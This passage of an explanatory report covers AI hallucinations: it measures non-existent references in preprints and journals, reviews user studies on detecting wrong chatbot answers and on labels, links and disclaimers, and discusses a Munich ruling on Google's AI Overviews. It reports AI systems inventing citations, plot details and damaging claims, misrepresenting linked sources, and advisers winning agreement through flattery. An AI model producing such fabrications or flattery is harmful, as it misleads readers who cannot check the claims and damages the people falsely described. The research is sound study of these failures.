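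Governments have received such material too. Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a $440,000 report after admitting that it had used generative AI and that the report contained errors, including some in its citations. South Africa withdrew a national AI policy that cited sources that do not exist.

### Non-existent citations in published papers

Invented scientific references can be counted more reliably than invented details in news stories, because a database can show whether a paper with a given title exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles.

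They searched for each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic references and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked for the remaining titles on Google Scholar. Some real works still had no match, so the researchers did not count every unmatched reference as invented. They took the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT's release as the normal level of error, and counted only the excess above it:

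| | Excess as a share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total was in journal articles, which editors and reviewers are supposed to check. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

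The estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. If databases had become slower to index new work, some of the excess would be real papers. But the excess was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which slower indexing would not easily explain. The count also leaves out real papers cited for claims that do not appear in them, so it probably understates the number of faulty references.

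The invented references were spread over many papers, most of which had only a few. Authors with few earlier publications were more likely to include them. The share of invented references in published papers is far below the 8 to 22% of references that the models in Naser's audit probably fabricated, so authors must be catching many invented references or taking only a small share of their references from models.

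### Which errors come to light

None of the news stories gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many generated articles, books and recaps contained no mistakes. The stories also over-represent famous subjects, because people are more likely to notice mistakes about them. Min Jin Lee could say what she had not written, *Fallout* has fans who know its timeline, and the EFF has staff who notice when someone quotes it.

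Suppose that publishers print 100 invented details about famous subjects and 1,000 about obscure ones, and that readers notice half of the first group and 1% of the second. The press would report 50 errors about famous subjects and 10 about obscure ones. Famous subjects would account for more than four fifths of the reported errors but less than a tenth of all the errors.

Rosenbaum's quotations survived five rounds of editing, which suggests that editing alone is a poor safeguard. Editors can judge whether a sentence is clear and consistent with the rest of a book without checking its source. An invented plot would pass the same test, and a reviewer who has not read the novel has even less reason to doubt it.

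### Whether readers can tell true answers from false ones

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 81% said they had received an inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, and 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy.

A larger experiment gives little support for that confidence. In June 2025 Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one question and one chatbot answer. The questions were about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block on a frictionless surface, and the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the possible answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63.

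That difference is 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. People did care a great deal about accuracy, since the difference in trust grew from 0.08 standard deviations to 1.9 once they learned which answers were right.

The experiment had only three questions, so it cannot give a general rate. Experts on house plants would probably have done better on the first one. Anyone who remembered school physics could work out the acceleration, but readers have no similar way to work out the plot of an unfamiliar novel, so they would probably do no better with a description of an obscure book.

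The clues people say they use to spot hallucinations are also of little help here. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants had noticed hallucinations. Of those, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and another 5% relied on intuition and common sense. These clues work for clumsy or absurd answers, but are less likely to expose a plausible invention, such as a dinner party that never happens in a 1920s Canadian novel.

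Readers may think better of a text because it is fluent. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, people who believed that a model had written a summary tended to find it clear and comprehensive, though they may have guessed that a model wrote it because it was clear. Their trust in a summary did not depend significantly on who they thought had written it. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts and found that people could not distinguish machine-written text from human writing. This finding concerns authorship, not accuracy, but it means that readers cannot reliably use style to decide which texts to check.

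### Advice that is always wrong

Repeated use of an assistant might teach people how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In the early conversations, an AI adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group.

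| | Followed the accurate AI adviser | Followed the inaccurate AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback learned to ignore the bad adviser. Without feedback, they followed the bad adviser 48% of the time and the good one 38%, a difference that Jones and colleagues do not treat as a real preference for wrong advice. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%.

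The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, slightly below chance, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist the advisers' arguments. The advisers had also been told to argue for a particular answer, which an ordinary description of a novel does not do. Still, a reader of generated background on an obscure book is in a similar position to the participants without feedback, because they know little about the subject and nobody will tell them later whether details such as the heroine's name were correct.

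A conversation persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the adviser's answer. This is the closest these experiments come to testing length, but it is weak evidence that longer descriptions are more convincing, because a conversation can also respond to a person's doubts. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

### Expressed doubt, labels and links

Warren and colleagues also tested ways of signalling how reliable an answer is. Some people saw a label for high or low confidence, some a percentage (85% or 30%), some source icons and some no indicator. The researchers assigned the confidence levels regardless of whether the answer was right.

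Readers gave answers marked with high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those marked with low confidence 3.62. In the same groups, correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so an arbitrary label influenced people about as much as whether the answer was correct. The two effects appeared to be independent, so they can be added. If every correct answer had been marked with high confidence and every wrong one with low confidence, the gap would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.15, and readers would still have rated wrong answers nearly as high as right ones.

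People also disagree about what such a label means. In interviews with eight AI users, some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct, some the share of the answer that was accurate, and some how closely it matched its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to check it herself.

Kim, Liao and colleagues studied the phrases models use to express doubt in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). According to Warren and colleagues' summary, the study showed that expressed uncertainty affects both trust and reliance, but that small changes in phrasing make a large difference.

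In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US adults read answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on public affairs, such as whether gun control reduces crime. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same when the links were broken or the references were invented.

One benefit of references was that people who saw them clicked more and spent more time on the results, which gave them a chance to discover a bad source. But across the experiment, people who trusted the answers more spent less time evaluating them. Colouring the text by how certain the model was reduced trust, even when the colours marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. It also reduced clicking and the time people spent.

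Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, found the opposite of Li and Aral's result on trust. In two experiments with 208 people in total, participants trusted an answer more, and found it easier to check, when a colour showed how factual each phrase was likely to be. These smaller experiments rated every phrase, whereas Li and Aral marked selected passages, which may explain the disagreement. Neither result settles whether colours help, because a good label should raise trust in true statements and lower it in false ones, and a change in average trust doesn't show whether it does both.

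In one experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. With obscure subjects, readers could reject many true details, since a checker often marks these as doubtful because it cannot find them.

### Background that nobody asked for

All these experiments gave people a question and an answer. Generated background can reach readers who have no question in mind. For example, a bookshop might add a generated paragraph about the plot and the author to every book it lists. A reader who came for the price or the publication date has little reason to check that paragraph, and no prior knowledge to check it against.

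People mostly check a chatbot's answers when they have a reason to. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, only 14 of the 1,000 people said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. The most common reasons for checking were to be sure of a fact for themselves (58.5%) and to be sure before passing it on (52.2%), while 38.9% checked because the subject was important. When asked where it mattered to know that a chatbot was unsure, 79% said medical advice, 59% everyday information and 42% games and entertainment. Checking a paragraph about an old novel would probably be a low priority for most readers. These figures are self-reported and may exaggerate how often people check.

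Accurate facts elsewhere on the page may also make the paragraph more believable. A catalogue entry gives an author, year and page count, which a librarian took from the book itself. A reader who recognizes one of these facts as correct may assume that the description next to them is equally reliable. Jones and colleagues found that people followed an AI adviser more often when they could see that its earlier advice had been right. The summer reading list also mixed accurate and invented information, listing real books by Ray Bradbury and Françoise Sagan alongside invented ones attributed to other well-known authors.

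This explanation is plausible but untested. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, one adviser gave both the accurate and the final advice, while a catalogue page mixes two sources. A direct test would show people the same generated paragraphs, half of them containing invented details, either alone or beneath a genuine catalogue entry, and ask which statements they believe. It should also record how many people look anything up without being told to.

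Errors in generated text would seldom be corrected by chance once the text is published. Someone who asks a chatbot about a novel may notice that the answer doesn't match what they remember and ask again, but a paragraph on a shop's website stays the same for every visitor. Other sites can also copy the paragraph, and a web search will then find pages that seem to support its invented details.

### Four ways to display generated text

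A website that wants to use generated background can print a general disclaimer, label each passage, give a source for each claim, or leave out whatever has no source. The imaginary novel *The Lamps of Kerrow* shows what each choice costs. Of the 12 claims in its generated description, the sources support 5, contradict 2 and leave 5 unsettled, 3 of which are true. With a checker that makes no mistakes, the results are:

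| | Claims displayed | False claims displayed | True claims left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | 12 | 4, unmarked | 0 |
| Label on each claim | 12 | 4, marked as contradicted or unconfirmed | 0 |
| Source for each claim where one exists | 12 | 4, without a source | 0 |
| Omission when no source exists | 5 | 0 | 3 |

**A general disclaimer** does not reduce coverage, but there is little evidence that it helps. In the nearest test, Li and Aral showed some people Google's explanation of how its AI Overviews work, including their drawbacks. On average, it changed neither trust nor willingness to share. Among people who had never used generative AI, it increased both. The text also assured readers that good web results reduce errors, so a blunter warning might work better. But a disclaimer that appears on every page doesn't show readers which details are invented, because it applies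 equally to the port where *The Lamps of Kerrow* is set, which is in the story, and to the prize, which the model made up.

A notice that a passage is AI-generated also does not help a reader find the false sentence, though it may lower trust in the whole passage. When Li and Aral presented identical information as either AI output or ordinary search results, people trusted the AI version less, but this was the only result that did not hold up under a further statistical check.

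**A label on each claim** at least separates doubtful claims from confirmed ones. It keeps all 12 claims but marks 7 as contradicted or unconfirmed, and 3 of those 7 are true. The small effects that Warren and colleagues measured suggest that many readers would believe the marked claims anyway. Since there is no good reason to display a claim that a reliable source contradicts, it would be better to remove the 2 contradicted claims and label only the 5 unconfirmed ones.

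**A source for each claim** lets readers check for errors. In December 2024, Google's AI Overview gave a release date, two directors and a plot for *Encanto 2*, a film that did not exist. Willison explains that the details came from a fan site for imagined sequels, which was clear to anyone who followed the link. But invalid links raise trust as much as valid ones, and many people do not open them. Some people interviewed by Warren and colleagues said they would skip the sources if they were in a hurry. They preferred to see the relevant passage quoted beside the claim, which takes less effort to check than a link.

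A website should also find sources separately instead of asking a model to add links to text it has already written. About 31% of the citations that Seo and colleagues examined misrepresented the page they linked to. Such a link is worse for readers than no link, because it makes a false claim look verified.

**Omission** is the only one of the four that requires nothing of the reader. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared omitting doubtful content with highlighting it and with replacing it with vaguer wording, in an experiment where 148 people each completed four tasks. Warren and colleagues report in their review of such work that removing false content can increase trust. Greater trust is desirable only if the remaining text is more accurate, so the benefit depends on the checker's accuracy.

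The checker need not be perfect. If it wrongly accepted one in ten of the 7 claims that the sources do not support, it would let through fewer than one on average, and any it let through might still be true. Lost coverage is a bigger problem. Omitting unsupported claims would remove 3 of the 8 true claims from the description of *The Lamps of Kerrow*. It would also remove about half the text of GPT-5's descriptions of obscure rivers if the only source were each river's English Wikipedia page. Many novels have only a catalogue entry, so omission would leave them with no description.

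Omissions can also mislead readers who assume a short description is complete. Willison makes this point about research tools that leave out important facts because their searches missed them. If no available source describes the plot, saying so would prevent this misunderstanding.

No experiment has compared all four options on obscure subjects, and most of the evidence concerns trust rather than whether readers come to believe false claims. Omission still has the strongest case for little-known works, because the other three options leave readers to judge statements that they mostly cannot judge, and omission removes text that the publisher cannot confirm either.

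### Who is responsible for a generated statement

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews. Two related publishing companies had sued after searches for their name in January produced answers that began with "Yes" and linked them to subscription scams. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site that describes the written judgment, neither company had any connection with the firms that the overviews associated with it. The article that both overviews cited first did not mention the publishers.

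German courts have long treated a search engine as an intermediary, which becomes liable for a page only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to apply this rule, for three reasons:

1. An AI Overview answers in its own words and with its own structure, so it is Google's own statement and not a list of other people's pages.
2. The false connection appeared in none of the linked sources.
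3. The publishers could not sue the owners of those sources, who had never made the claim, so without a claim against Google they would have had no adequate remedy.

The court also found that Google could have compared the overview with its sources. The publishers had notified Google on 2 February, and a search eight days later still produced a similar text. The judgment forbids Google from repeating the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

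Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that someone who makes a self-contained statement remains liable for it even if readers could disprove it with further research. The experiments on readers support the court on this point. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but this hardly helps them recognize a particular wrong answer, and few check consistently.

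The judges noted that the overview contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so it is unclear whether a prominent disclaimer would have changed the outcome. But the court also said that an overview would lose most of its use if people had to verify every link, which suggests that a disclaimer would not have helped much.

The court ruled against the publishers over the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, because it did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not proved it false. Security Management reports that AI-generated statements have no free speech protection under the ruling. PPC Land gives a more qualified account, in which the court treated one of the statements as an opinion but gave it little weight because it rested on a false fact and came mainly from an algorithm.

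The judgment is a preliminary injunction, and Google announced an appeal in June, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports. Other German courts have reached related conclusions. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists three:

- **Frankfurt, September 2025:** the court accepted that Google could in principle be liable under competition law. It dismissed the case because the overview in question turned out not to be false.
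- **Hamburg, September 2025:** the court applied the law on personality rights, which protects reputation, to a chatbot's invention.
- **Hamm, May 2026:** the court based a similar duty on the law against unfair competition, and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system produces. That goes further than the Munich judgment, which concerned a company that had built the system and controlled its algorithms. A bookshop that buys its descriptions from an AI company has much less control, but it does choose to publish them. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, whom Willison quotes, argue that a company should be as responsible for AI summaries as it would be for those of writers it hired.

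Even a broad rule of this kind would do little to prevent false statements about a forgotten novel. The Munich case depended on a business whose reputation had suffered and that could prove the statements false. If a catalogue misnames a dead novelist's heroine or invents a prize for the book, there may be nobody with a right to sue.
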